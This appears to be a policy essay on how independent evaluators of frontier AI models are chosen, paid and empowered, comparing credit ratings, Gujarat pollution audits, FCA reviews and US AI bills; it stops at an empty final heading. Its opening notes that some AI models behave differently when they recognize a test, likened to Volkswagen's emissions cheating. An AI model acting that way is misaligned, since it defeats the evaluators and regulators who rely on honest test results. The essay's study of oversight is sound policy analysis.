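Someone with the power to act must then respond, as Volkswagen's emissions fraud showed. The engineers who found the first evidence, a small team at West Virginia University, had no such power. In 2013 they measured the exhaust of diesel cars on ordinary roads. Their report, published in May 2014, showed that one Volkswagen emitted up to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. For more than a year, the company blamed technical faults and unusual driving conditions. It confessed in September 2015,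 after American regulators refused to approve its 2016 diesel models without a proper explanation. Its software had recognized official tests and reduced emissions only while they lasted.

Some AI models also behave differently when they recognize a test, so an AI evaluator may well get a surprising result that the company disputes, as the West Virginia team did. The NTSB's 90-day deadline for a reply would be too long. A legislature could require the regulator to answer an AI tester's warning within two weeks, in public where security allows, and let the regulator hold back the model in the meantime.

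Automatically blocking any model that failed a test would in effect let the tester impose a sanction, although it would be simpler. The developer would then have a strong claim to challenge every choice the tester made, and the tester would have to defend its result as if it were a verdict. A certifier that can withhold a certificate already has this kind of power, even though it cannot fine anyone. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) avoids much of this problem because it can say what went wrong without deciding what should happen to anyone.

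Finally, the regulator must be able to understand the tester's results. If all the specialists work for the tester, the officials who decide on a recall may accept every finding without question, or let the developer talk them out of a sound one. The FAA had the power to stop the 737 MAX but did not know enough about MCAS to use that power. A regulator with a separate AI tester would therefore still need its own experts, though fewer than if it ran every test itself.

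## Who chooses and pays the evaluators

A testing body with its own director and staff still has to get its work and money from someone. How much this affects its results depends on who pays for a test, who selects the tester, and who receives the findings. People often confuse these three decisions.

Who selects the evaluator probably matters more than who pays, although payment gets the most attention. A company that pays for a test cannot easily reward a lenient tester if someone else decides who gets the next job. Who receives the findings matters too, because even a scrupulous report does little good if only the developer sees it. Sending it to a public body may not help either. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) found in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* that almost every evaluation body in their sample lacked the power to act on its findings.

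The table shows four ways to combine payment and selection.

| Who pays | Who selects the evaluator | Example | Whom the evaluator has reason to please |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company | The company | Credit ratings | The company |
| The company | The regulator, or the company with the regulator's approval | The British financial regulator's outside reviews | Both |
| All companies, through a levy | The administrators of a fund | A 2026 proposal for AI | The administrators |
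| The regulator | The regulator | Laboratories that crash-test cars for the US government | The regulator |

### Credit ratings before 2008

Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks bundled home loans into securities and paid credit rating agencies of their choice to judge how safe the securities were. If one agency refused to give the top rating, AAA, the bank would go to another that would, according to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026). An agency often earned its full fee only if the bank used its rating, so a harsh judgment cost it money immediately. The official American inquiry into the crisis found that 83 percent of the mortgage securities that Moody's rated AAA in 2006 were later downgraded.

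Bad forecasting explains part of this failure. The agencies had little experience of house prices falling across the whole country, and an agency with no financial interest could have made the same mistake. But two studies cited in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) suggest that money mattered too. Griffin and Tang found that, within a single agency, the team that monitored existing ratings was more accurate than the business-oriented team that issued them. Strobl and Xia compared an agency that charged the companies it rated with one that charged investors. The two agencies' ratings of the same companies differed more when the first agency seemed to have more business at stake, which honest forecasting errors would not easily explain.

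Reforms still let banks choose their rating agency. In 2008 New York's attorney general persuaded the agencies to charge upfront for their work, so they lost less money if they disappointed a client. In 2010 the US Senate voted for a board that would assign an agency to each new security of this kind. The final law required the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to study the idea first, and the SEC never set up the board.

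### AI companies that invite their own evaluators

AI companies now choose their own evaluators too. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised outside evaluators continuing, "employee-like" access to the company. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) named the consulting firm Accenture as a partner that would test its models and safeguards from inside the company. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in such work over five years.

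*Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic is paying Accenture directly, although Anthropic acknowledged that pooled or government money would be better. Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, so it has commercial reasons unrelated to evaluation to stay on good terms with Anthropic.

On the day of that announcement, more than 100 researchers and other specialists published an open letter, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They wanted evaluators to control their own reports, refuse any payment that depends on the findings, and have no other significant business with the company. Accenture appears to fail the last condition. The signatories also wanted each company to host several evaluators and let them explain publicly where they disagree, which would make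 an unusually lenient evaluator easier to spot.

Anthropic has since added other evaluators. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) announced employee-like access for a team from METR, a nonprofit evaluator, and work with SecureBio. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reported that Anthropic cannot veto METR's conclusions. However, EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that Anthropic can require METR to redact some sensitive findings. How much this limits METR depends on who decides which findings are sensitive.

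OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on November 16. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) praised the choice of assessors but argued that their access fell short of what OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged in September.

An evaluator that works at a company's invitation can still criticize it bluntly. In a February 2026 report, Anthropic argued that the risk of its models causing a catastrophe by automating research was very low. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim. Anthropic gave METR more access eight months after the Anthropic report.

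In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) is unconvinced because Anthropic can withdraw METR's access whenever it likes. Gyges also quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. One critical review cannot settle this disagreement. A harder test would come if METR reached a conclusion that threatened to delay an important release. METR has traditionally relied on donations instead of fees from developers, so a rule about payment would do little to protect it. It depends on Anthropic for access, and only a legal right to that access would remove the dependence.

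### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on what happens when companies lose control over their examiners comes from Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Since 1996, factories there with high pollution potential had been required to hire a certified private auditor every year. The auditor visited three times to measure air and water pollution and sent a report to the factory and the state regulator.

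The system already limited audit firms to three years in a row at the same factory, and the regulator could revoke the certification of auditors who filed false reports. But factories still chose and paid their auditors, and competition had driven the price below the cost of doing the job. Factories reported paying about 24,000 rupees (then about $480) on average, while a proper audit of a typical textile factory cost around 40,000. At that price, many auditors could not have been taking all the required measurements.

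Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator to test a different system on all 473 factories subject to these audits in the Ahmedabad and Surat regions. They randomly placed 233 factories under the new system for 2009 and 2010 and left 240 under the old one. Under the new system, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a flat 45,000 rupees per audit from a central pool. Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 percent of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.

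In the second year, the auditors' pay also depended on how closely their readings matched the repeat checks. The more accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000. Near the end of that year, the colleges also checked a sample of factories under the old system, where the auditors did not expect a check. The researchers could then compare auditors' reports under each system with a second team's measurements at the same factories.

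| Measure | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings falsely reported as within the legal limit | 29% | About 5% |
| Auditors' readings for airborne particles that fell just below the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Repeat readings for airborne particles that fell just below the limit | 19% | 14% |
| Average understatement of pollution, in standard deviations | 0.30 | About 0.09 |

Under the old system, auditors reported particle pollution just below the limit, meaning between 75 and 100 percent of it, at nearly three-quarters of factories, although 59 percent of the repeat readings were over the limit. The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80 percent, but auditors still understated pollution slightly on average.

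Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, 15 of them in the second year. These firms were 18 percentage points less likely to report readings within the limit at the factories where the researchers had assigned and paid them. Since the same firms behaved differently when their incentives changed, the improvement did not come simply from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones. This suggests that vetting an evaluator's character and credentials is a poor substitute for changing who controls its work.

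Factories under the new system also polluted less. About six months after the last audit visits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than the comparison group's. The decline came mostly from water pollution and from the dirtiest factories, which faced the regulator's harshest penalties. The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. A few extremely dirty factories in the comparison group inflated the difference, and limiting the influence of the most extreme readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

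The experiment cannot show which reform caused the effect, because every factory under the new system received all of them. There were too few factories to test each reform separately, and the reforms probably depended on one another. Central payment would not have stopped factories from shopping for a lenient auditor if they had still been able to choose. Auditors who were paid more but faced no checks could have kept the extra money and invented the readings as before.

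The evidence that rewarding accuracy mattered is weaker. Reported pollution under the new system rose by about 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, when the bonuses began. But the researchers introduced the bonuses everywhere at once, so something else could have contributed to the rise. A legislature that copied only the central pool would have no good reason to expect an 80 percent fall in false reports.

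Applying the same package to AI would be harder for three reasons. Pollution at a factory outlet has a true value that a second team can measure, while a model's success rate at cyberattacks depends on how hard the testers try to draw out its abilities. The researchers could draw on 42 audit firms in the first year, far more than the number of organizations that can test a frontier model. A 20 percent chance of a repeat check would deter only an evaluator with many assignments. One that tests three models a year would have about an even chance of escaping a check that year, so an AI regulator would need to repeat a much larger share of tests.

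### Reviews that the firm pays for and the regulator controls

If Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) is worried about a bank or insurer, it can order a review by an outside expert, whom the law calls a skilled person. According to the FCA's *Skilled person reviews*, the regulator may hire the expert itself or let the firm nominate one for its approval. In both cases, the FCA sets the scope of the review and the firm pays for it.

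In practice the firm usually nominates the expert. The FCA appointed the expert in only five of the 31 reviews it ordered in the year to March 2026, and in none of the eight it ordered in the following three months. A veto stops a firm from picking someone plainly unsuitable, but the firm can still pick the most sympathetic of the acceptable candidates.

Only 11 organizations carried out the 31 reviews, so a reviewer that wants more work needs to stay acceptable to both the FCA, which approves reviewers, and the firms, which nominate them. These pressures may partly cancel out. The FCA's figures do not show whether experts nominated by firms are more lenient, and a simple comparison with those the FCA appoints itself would mislead if the FCA's appointments are in the more serious cases.

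The 19 reviews completed that year cost £47.6 million, an average of £2.5 million each. A leading AI developer could afford that, but a small company might not be able to. An AI regulator could let developers nominate evaluators for routine checks and appoint the evaluator itself when the result might lead to a fine or a recall. Either way, the regulator would set the questions in advance, so the developer could not narrow the test to what its model does well.

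### What a levy pays for

Under a levy, a company's payment is not tied to a particular test. The usual American example is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which Congress created in 2002 after accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. The board oversees the firms that audit public companies. Public companies and stockbrokers must pay it an annual fee, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) approves its budget.

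This levy funds the overseer, but a public company still chooses and pays its own auditor. The 2002 law moved that choice from the executives to a committee of outside directors. Three former SEC chairmen had argued for making companies change auditors regularly, as Duflo and colleagues point out, but Congress did not require it. In 2024 the board's inspectors found serious deficiencies in 39 percent of the audits they reviewed. They look for risky audits, so the typical one is probably better. Still, two decades of inspections have not made up for the conflict of interest or ordinary carelessness.

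The board also shows that a regulator can have independent funding without separating its functions. The levy has funded a board that writes auditing standards, inspects audit firms and fines those that break the standards, a combination much like the European Commission's. The SEC provides an outside check, since it must approve the standards and can overturn the penalties.

Secrecy mattered as much as money. Between 2015 and 2017, the accounting firm KPMG obtained confidential lists of the audits the board planned to inspect. The lists came from current and former board staff, including one who had left for a job at KPMG and another who wanted one. KPMG staff then reviewed the paperwork for those audits, and in 2019 the firm agreed to pay the SEC $50 million. The Gujarat auditors had no such warning of repeat checks. An AI regulator would have to protect its list of planned repeat tests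 as carefully as the test questions, especially if its staff hope to work for developers later.

Companies that pay a levy can also gain influence over its terms. American drug makers have paid fees toward the government's review of new medicines since 1992, and they cannot choose the reviewer. But Congress must renew the fees every five years, and before each renewal the Food and Drug Administration negotiates with the industry over terms such as review times. Under a similar system, AI developers could press for deadlines too short for thorough testing. A permanent levy would give them fewer chances to do so.

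### A fund and a licensing body for AI evaluators

Kalkar and colleagues propose a levy to pay for the evaluations themselves. The evaluators would be independent verification organizations (IVOs), the private bodies that some American statutes and bills would license. A designating body would decide which organizations qualify, inspect samples of their work and suspend those that did it badly. It would not test AI systems itself, because it would then have to judge its own work or its competitors' work.

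A separately governed fund would collect compulsory fees from developers, assign the evaluators and pay them. A developer could object to an evaluator that had a documented conflict of interest or lacked the right qualifications, but could not choose the replacement. Before testing, the evaluator would write a plan of its questions and methods. The fund would then pay it for completing agreed stages of the work, and would not pay more for a favorable result or for finding more failures.

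Under the proposal, an evaluator's findings would be "evidence, not verdicts." The evaluator would report whether a particular version of a system met stated requirements under stated conditions, and a regulator or court would decide how to respond. The evaluator could also report that it had too little evidence to reach a conclusion, so a developer could not pass by withholding important records.

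The rules on who sees the findings are less satisfactory. The developer and the designating body would receive the full report, and the public a statement of the result and its limits. The regulator would get full access where corrective action was needed, but someone would have to decide that it was needed before the regulator had seen all the evidence. A warning might not get past the designating body, much as warnings about the French breast implants failed to reach the people who could act on them. Sending the regulator every full report automatically would be safer.

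Another weakness is that the fund would sit within the designating body, which could itself be part of a regulatory agency. If that agency also wrote the rules and prosecuted developers, evaluators would depend on the prosecutor for their licenses, assignments and income. Separate governance would help, but the agency's leaders could weaken it, as they could any other internal barrier. The designating body should therefore be outside the regulator, and its fee should be set by statute.

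The plan may also be too slow. Evaluators would bid for assignments by submitting test plans, and a committee would choose among them. Yet leading developers release a new model about every two months on average, by the paper's estimate. Approving a group of evaluators in advance and assigning them in rotation would be faster. Most of the institutions in the proposal do not exist yet, and nearly all of them would need the same few specialists.

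### Evaluators who depend on the regulator

A regulator can avoid industry money by paying evaluators from its own budget, as the American car-safety agency does. This is simple, and no developer can threaten the evaluator's income. But an evaluator that gets most of its work from one regulator has reason to find what that regulator expects. The European Commission's rules, for example, do not stop it from hiring the same laboratory repeatedly.

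There is no direct evidence of this bias among AI evaluators, because compelled evaluation is so new. The closest comparison comes from forensic science. In an experiment published in 2013, the psychologist Daniel Murrie and three colleagues paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to assess the same offenders' files. The researchers led some of the experts to believe they were working for the prosecution and others to believe they were working for the defense. The prosecution group tended to rate the same offenders as more dangerous than the defense group did.

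The gap was larger on a psychopathy checklist, which requires a lot of judgment, than on a scale based mainly on facts such as age and past convictions. By analogy, an evaluator hired by a regulator would have little room to bias a count of successful cyberattacks, but much more in deciding how hard to test the model or whether its safeguards were "adequate." The experiment involved a single short job, so it does not show whether years of repeat business make this bias worse.

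Some American states have given crime laboratories a financial interest in convictions by making defendants pay a laboratory fee only if they are convicted. Nobody has measured how many results this has changed. Still, it is easy to avoid the same incentive in AI regulation by never paying for evaluations out of the fines they lead to.

An evaluator that wants to please a regulator may also be too lenient, because a regulator that has praised a developer may hope a test finds nothing wrong. Safeguards should therefore penalize evaluators for understating problems as well as for overstating them.

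Kalkar and colleagues propose banning extra pay for finding failures. This addresses the most direct incentive, but an evaluator may still want the next contract. Assigning evaluators by rotation would weaken that motive, as long as the officials who run the rotation are not also building the case. A second laboratory could also repeat important tests without knowing the first result or what the regulator suspects. The proposed fund would reserve money for repeat tests, and neither the developers nor the original evaluator could block them.

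Regulators can also test the evaluators. In 2014 Houston moved its troubled crime laboratory from the police department to an independent center, which began secretly adding made-up cases to its analysts' ordinary work. An AI regulator could do the same with models whose abilities it already knows. It might send evaluators one model with a planted weakness and another without it, and see whether they miss the weakness or report one that isn't there.

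The regulator and the industry could also fund evaluators jointly. The Health Effects Institute, which studies air pollution, gets its money from both the US Environmental Protection Agency and the motor industry. One of its committees oversees the research and another reviews the results, independently of the sponsors and of each other. An evaluator funded this way would gain little by favouring one sponsor over the other, though it might become reluctant to say anything controversial.

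The developer also needs protection, because a biased evaluator can do the most harm when nobody else can examine its work. If the evaluator had to hand over its original plan and complete records, the developer's experts could rerun the test. Doing this for every routine evaluation would be expensive, but a rerun would cost little compared with a recall or a fine of 3 percent of worldwide turnover.

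## How American AI laws and bills divide the functions

American legislators have mostly kept the power to fine AI developers away from the officials who write the rules. In California and New York, and in two federal proposals from the summer of 2026, a government lawyer has to sue the developer, and a court sets the penalty. Legislators have done less to separate the officials who write the rules from the people who evaluate the models. One of the federal proposals also lets a single cabinet member order a developer to stop using a model and then rule on the developer's objections.

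Both federal proposals came from Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. The first was a June discussion draft, which Trahan's office outlined in its *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act*. The second was a July bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026). The table compares them with the two state laws. CAISI is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing office.

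| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | June federal draft | July FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Enacted 2025 | Enacted 2025 | Discussion draft | Introduced |
| Who fills in the details of the statute | Developer, in its own safety framework | Developer, and an office in the state's financial regulator | Developer, with voluntary CAISI guidelines | Developer, under minimum rules from a Commerce official |
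| Who examines the developer | Any outsider it chooses to hire | Any outsider it chooses to hire | IVO licensed by CAISI | Outside auditor, plus a licensed IVO for the largest companies |
| Who selects and pays the examiner | Developer | Developer | Developer | Developer |
| Who brings the charge | State attorney general | State attorney general | US or state attorneys general | US or state attorneys general |
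| Who finds a breach and sets the fine | Court | Court | Court | Court |
| Who reviews the decision | Higher court | Higher court | Higher court | Higher court |

The July bill went to committee on July 23, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). Saxena (2026) reported in mid-September that no committee-approved AI bill had reached the House floor (*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

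### State laws that hold developers to their own promises

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must explain how the developer decides whether a model could be catastrophically dangerous and how the developer responds to the danger, but the state does not set the limits. Developers must also report serious incidents to the state's emergency services office. If a developer breaks its own framework, misleads the public about its risks or fails to report an incident, the state attorney general can ask a court for a penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

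California could not have used SB 53 to order the developer in the disputed test to open its model to evaluators. If the developer had hired the evaluators itself, and its framework promised "adequate safeguards" against cyberattacks, the attorney general would first have to learn about the result, perhaps from an employee, since the law protects whistleblowers. A judge with no stake in the test would then hear the complaint about the missing filters and decide what "adequate" meant without deferring to a regulator.

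The developer would therefore get a more independent decision than from the European Commission, but it would also have written the standard and chosen the tester. It could have written a framework that openly allowed 18 successful attacks in 200 attempts, or one too vague for anyone to prove a breach. Manning's warning about agencies that write vague rules applies here to companies, although a court has no reason to defer to a company's reading of its own promise.

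New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, creates an office to write rules for large AI developers and report on them each year. The office is part of the Department of Financial Services, which regulates the state's banks and insurers. The attorney general must go to court to seek the Act's main penalties, which are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The department can penalize banks itself, so New York has separated rule-writing from fines more clearly for AI developers than for banks.

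The *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office groups Illinois's SB 315 with the California and New York laws as closely related frontier-safety statutes that the July bill was meant to override.

Another California bill, SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would have had the state attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI developers. A certified developer would have gained a defense against some lawsuits over harm its models caused. A certifier that wanted to keep its designation would have had reason to please the attorney general, who, as the state's chief prosecutor, was also the official most likely to sue its clients.

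### What the White House asks of developers

CAISI tests models by agreement with the companies but does not write binding rules or impose fines. Its tests have become harder to refuse since the president's June order on pre-release assessments. Hashim and colleagues think the administration's current approach is already close to licensing, so a bill requiring approval before release would in effect formalize it.

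On September 29 the White House added a second executive order and an accord with the industry. The vice president presented both as a way of working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). The Director of National Intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) lead the task force responsible for the work (Ruberry 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). The task force adopted its charter in mid-October (Gold 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*) and told companies to report incidents (Stan 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

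On December 3 the task force's leaders and the companies agreed on deadlines for four goals of the accord. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX are to hire outside safety auditors by the end of December, and Stan reported that control standards and reviews by company boards are due in January. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a Semafor report that the accord is nonbinding, so a company that misses a deadline would not be breaking a rule that carries a fine.

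The FTC chairman's role makes the accord more enforceable than it appears. The FTC can treat a company's broken public promise as a deceptive practice, so in principle it could pursue a developer that announced an audit and never held one. The chairman would then vote on whether to charge a company with missing a deadline the chairman had helped to set, and could later vote on whether the company had broken the law. Even a voluntary accord can therefore combine these functions, and no statute limits how it does so.

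### Private evaluators with a federal license

The June draft would have given CAISI $100 million a year for three years, plus fees from developers and evaluators. CAISI would have evaluated AI systems, published voluntary standards and licensed the independent verification organizations (IVOs) that developers had to hire. Kalkar and colleagues later warned against letting one body both license and test. CAISI might have been reluctant to license an IVO whose methods made its own look weak.

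The July bill would instead have a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security license IVOs and write the minimum requirements for developers' safety frameworks. An outside auditor would check once a year whether a large developer had followed its framework. If the developer had more than $5 billion in revenue and had spent at least $10 billion on AI over three years, a licensed IVO would also judge whether its framework and safeguards were good enough.

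The bill's definition of "good enough" leaves much to judgment. A developer's safeguards must ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The bill defines that as a foreseeable risk that a single incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage. The June draft left out the single-incident requirement, according to FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, a comparison with the state laws. Even with that requirement restored, two honest evaluators could disagree about whether a model that might cure a disease justifies a small chance of a disaster.

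The Under Secretary would have considerable influence over how IVOs answer that question. To get a license, an IVO must submit a plan of its tests and methods, and the Under Secretary must find every element adequate. The Under Secretary would also set minimum requirements for assessments, order extra assessments, and revoke licenses. The bill repeatedly requires IVOs to be independent of the AI industry, but not of the official who writes the rules.

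### How the disputed test would go under the July bill

If an IVO's attacks succeeded in 18 of 200 attempts and it concluded that the safeguards were inadequate, it would send its report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not withhold it. This is better than Kalkar and colleagues' proposal, in which the regulator gets the full report only when corrective action is needed. The developer would have 14 days to explain how it would respond to the recommended fixes, and the IVO would then have seven days to say whether that response was enough.

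If the developer objects that the IVO tested a version without filters, the Under Secretary can order another assessment to reproduce the result. The bill doesn't require a different IVO to do it, but a sensible Under Secretary would choose one. If the objection is about what counts as acceptable risk, the IVO decides first, using a method the Under Secretary approved. This stage doesn't require a court or tribunal.

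The developer might then do nothing and still avoid a fine. The U.S. House of Representatives text lists the breaches of the IVO requirements that a court can punish with fines of up to $1 million a day. They include failing to hire an IVO, denying it access, failing to respond to its report and misrepresenting the response. The list does not include leaving the safeguards inadequate or rejecting the recommended fix. The attorney general could still sue if the developer had broken its own framework, which is much the same test as California's.

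The bill therefore separates fines from rule-writing partly by not basing fines on the hardest question, which is whether a model was too dangerous. A judge can easily decide whether a company hired an IVO, but would face the question of danger mainly through an order to stop the model. The bill handles those orders very differently.

### Whom an IVO would want to please

A developer could replace a strict IVO with a more lenient licensed one. Credit rating agencies had the same weakness before 2008. To counter it, the bill requires the Under Secretary to revoke an IVO's license if a model it verified turns out not to meet the standard, unless the IVO had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to make.

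In a statement on Capitol Releases, Andrew Freedman, head of Fathom, a group that promotes this kind of oversight, favors a competitive market of verifiers "accountable for real-world outcomes." But catastrophes should be rare even when evaluators are careless. If a lenient IVO approved models that had a 1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe each year, there would be about a 90 percent chance of no catastrophe in ten years. The Under Secretary would therefore usually have to check the IVO's work to discover leniency before a catastrophe revealed it.

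The threat could also make IVOs too strict. An IVO that recommends 40 fixes has a better defense than one that recommends four, even if most of the 40 are useless. Lawsuits would do little to correct either error, because the bill allows claims against a licensed IVO over catastrophic harm only for deaths or serious injuries caused by its willful misconduct. By contrast, the patients who sued TÜV over their breast implants only had to argue that it had been careless.

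### Orders to stop a model

An IVO that considers a catastrophe imminent must tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary, who appoints the Under Secretary, can then suspend the model's development, release or internal use. The Secretary must consult the Under Secretary but does not need their agreement. This first order, which the bill calls provisional, can take effect without advance notice if the danger is too urgent to allow it.

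The developer has 10 days to ask for a hearing. The Secretary must hold it and decide within 30 days of the request, either personally or through a hearing officer the Secretary chooses. The Secretary must show that "adequate evidence" supports the order and give the developer all the information behind it. This is more than the European Commission's procedure offers a developer. But the Secretary, who issued the order, also makes the final decision on whether it was justified.

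A provisional order lasts up to 45 days, and courts can review it only on constitutional grounds until the Secretary replaces it with a final order. If the Secretary lets it expire, the developer may never get a ruling on whether the evidence justified it. At the pace developers now release models, a company could lose most of its lead over a rival in 45 days.

A final order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it. The developer can challenge it in the federal district court in Washington, but the judge may set the order aside only if it is unlawful, arbitrary or an abuse of discretion. The judge would ask whether the Secretary could reasonably have thought the risk too great given the 18 successes in 200, and could not make a fresh decision about the risk.

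A developer that ignores an order faces a civil penalty of up to $10 million a day. The attorney general has to sue for the penalty, so a court formally imposes it. But the bill prohibits the court in that case from reconsidering whether the order was valid, so the judge would decide only whether the developer disobeyed it. Moving the penalty to a court therefore achieves little, because the court must accept the regulator's position on the main dispute, which is whether the model was dangerous.

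Waiting for a full trial before stopping a model that could spread a dangerous cyberattack might take too long. The bill limits the power by making orders expire, requiring the Secretary to notify Congress within three days, and prohibiting a second provisional order based on the same facts. It also makes this procedure the only way for federal officials, including the president, to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. But an order can be issued quickly without going 45 days without a judge's review. Congress could give the developer a short court hearing within the first week while the order stayed in force.

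### Three proposals at the end of 2026

By early December, Trahan had revised the FRONTIER Act and two other proposals had appeared. Targeted News Service carried Senator Adam Schiff's announcement of one, the MONITOR Act, on December 3. The other, the SAFE AI Act, is a discussion draft from two House Democrats, Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, and a Republican, Celeste Maloy. The table uses the comparison by Hashim and colleagues.

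| Proposal | Status | Evaluators | Power over releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revised FRONTIER Act | Revised bill | IVOs | Government can block dangerous models |
| MONITOR Act | Introduced | IVOs | Developer needs approval before release |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Government evaluators inside companies | Commerce Secretary can block release |

When a developer needs approval before release, a refusal acts as a penalty. The government does not have to charge the developer, which loses sales while it waits. The usual American barrier between officials who investigate and those who decide does not cover initial licenses, so Congress would have to write a separate one into the MONITOR Act. Using independent verification organizations (IVOs) would help only if licensing officials could not override their findings or choose among them.

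The SAFE AI Act comes closest to the European Commission's arrangement. The government would set safety standards, place its own evaluators inside companies to test models even before internal use, and decide whether to block a release. CAISI could also require a company to limit how fast its models' capabilities grow, or to keep a specified level of human oversight. This would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. A limit negotiated with one company is both a rule and a judgment about that company, so the officials who set it would find it harder to stay neutral in a later dispute.

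In the disputed test, evaluators working inside the company could try the model with and without its filters on the same afternoon. They could also check the company's records to see whether the model had recognized the test. This would settle many factual disputes. But if the developer still disagreed about what "adequate" meant, it would be arguing with the government that wrote the standard, ran the test and controlled the release.

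Evaluators who spend years inside one company may also become too sympathetic to it. American bank regulators have long stationed examiners at the largest banks, and a 2009 review for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, led by the finance professor David Beim, found that the New York Fed's staff deferred too much to the banks they supervised. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps resident inspectors at power plants but has traditionally limited them to seven years at one plant. AI evaluators would probably need to move more often, since AI companies can change much faster than power plants.

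Government testing may still be the more practical choice. In comments on a proposed framework for frontier AI, the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) noted that there are only about five frontier laboratories, so government assessment could be faster and more independent than building a private industry of assessors from nothing. But a requirement for CAISI to assess every new model would work only if CAISI had enough staff and adequate tools. If the office fell behind, either releases would stop or officials would start approving models without assessing them properly.

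The SAFE AI Act would also make developers liable when their models do unintended things that harm other people. If an AI agent damaged someone's business, the owner could sue without waiting for CAISI to find a breach. Courts could then examine the facts independently of the regulator, but only after the harm had happened. The Act's strongest power, the Commerce Secretary's authority to issue emergency orders, would be available almost immediately. Most of its other measures would take 18 months to start, including most of the testing system meant to inform those orders.

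### The president's power to dismiss regulators

Congress has often tried to protect regulators from the president by limiting the reasons for dismissing them. In *Humphrey's Executor* (1935), the Supreme Court upheld such a limit for the FTC, whose commissioners the president could remove only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. President Trump dismissed one commissioner, Rebecca Slaughter, in March 2025 without alleging any of these, and lower courts ordered her reinstatement.

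In September 2025, in *Trump v. Slaughter*, the Supreme Court voted six to three to put that reinstatement on hold while it considered whether to overrule the 1935 decision. Under the order, a commissioner could lose office immediately, whatever the statute said, and spend many months in court trying to return. Congress would therefore be unwise to rely on legal limits on dismissal as an AI commission's main protection.

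The case makes almost no difference to the July FRONTIER Act. The Secretary of Commerce would appoint the Under Secretary, and the bill does not limit the reasons for dismissal. The June draft would also have put CAISI under a director appointed by the Secretary, as DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) notes. The president can dismiss the Secretary at any time, so an AI regulator inside the department would answer to the president.

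The president's power to dismiss agency heads also weakens institutional separation. Congress could create one agency to write AI rules, another to test models and a third to judge cases, but the president could dismiss the heads of all three. The separation would still keep investigators from judging their own work, which was Wils's concern. It would do much less to stop a president from punishing or favoring a particular company. The president can also dismiss the attorney general, who would sue for fines under the federal proposals.

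A tribunal has a better claim than a rule-writing agency to protection from dismissal by the president. In *Wiener v. United States* (1958), the Supreme Court ruled that the president could not dismiss a member of a commission that only judged war-damage claims, even though the statute had no provision on dismissal. The Court reasoned that Congress had meant the claims to be judged free of presidential pressure. Federal judges are even better protected because they hold office for life. That protection is a practical reason to send contested AI cases to ordinary courts instead of creating another commission.

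The president doesn't control state attorneys general either, and voters elect most of them. Under the July bill, they could opt in to receive reports and sue developers. They could then act on a breach that the federal government ignored. But if the US attorney general sued over the same breach, the state's case would have to pause while the federal one continued. A federal government that wanted to protect a developer could therefore sue and settle cheaply, provided the settlement resolved the claims.

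One attraction of a private IVO is that the president cannot dismiss its director, but the Constitution limits how much government power a private body can hold. In 2025 the Supreme Court upheld the Federal Communications Commission's use of a private company to help run a subsidy program, partly because the company was subordinate to the commission. An IVO that could block a model's release by itself would invite a legal challenge. Congress can let an IVO reach its findings independently, but would have to leave the binding decision to a public official or a court.

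### Objections from both sides

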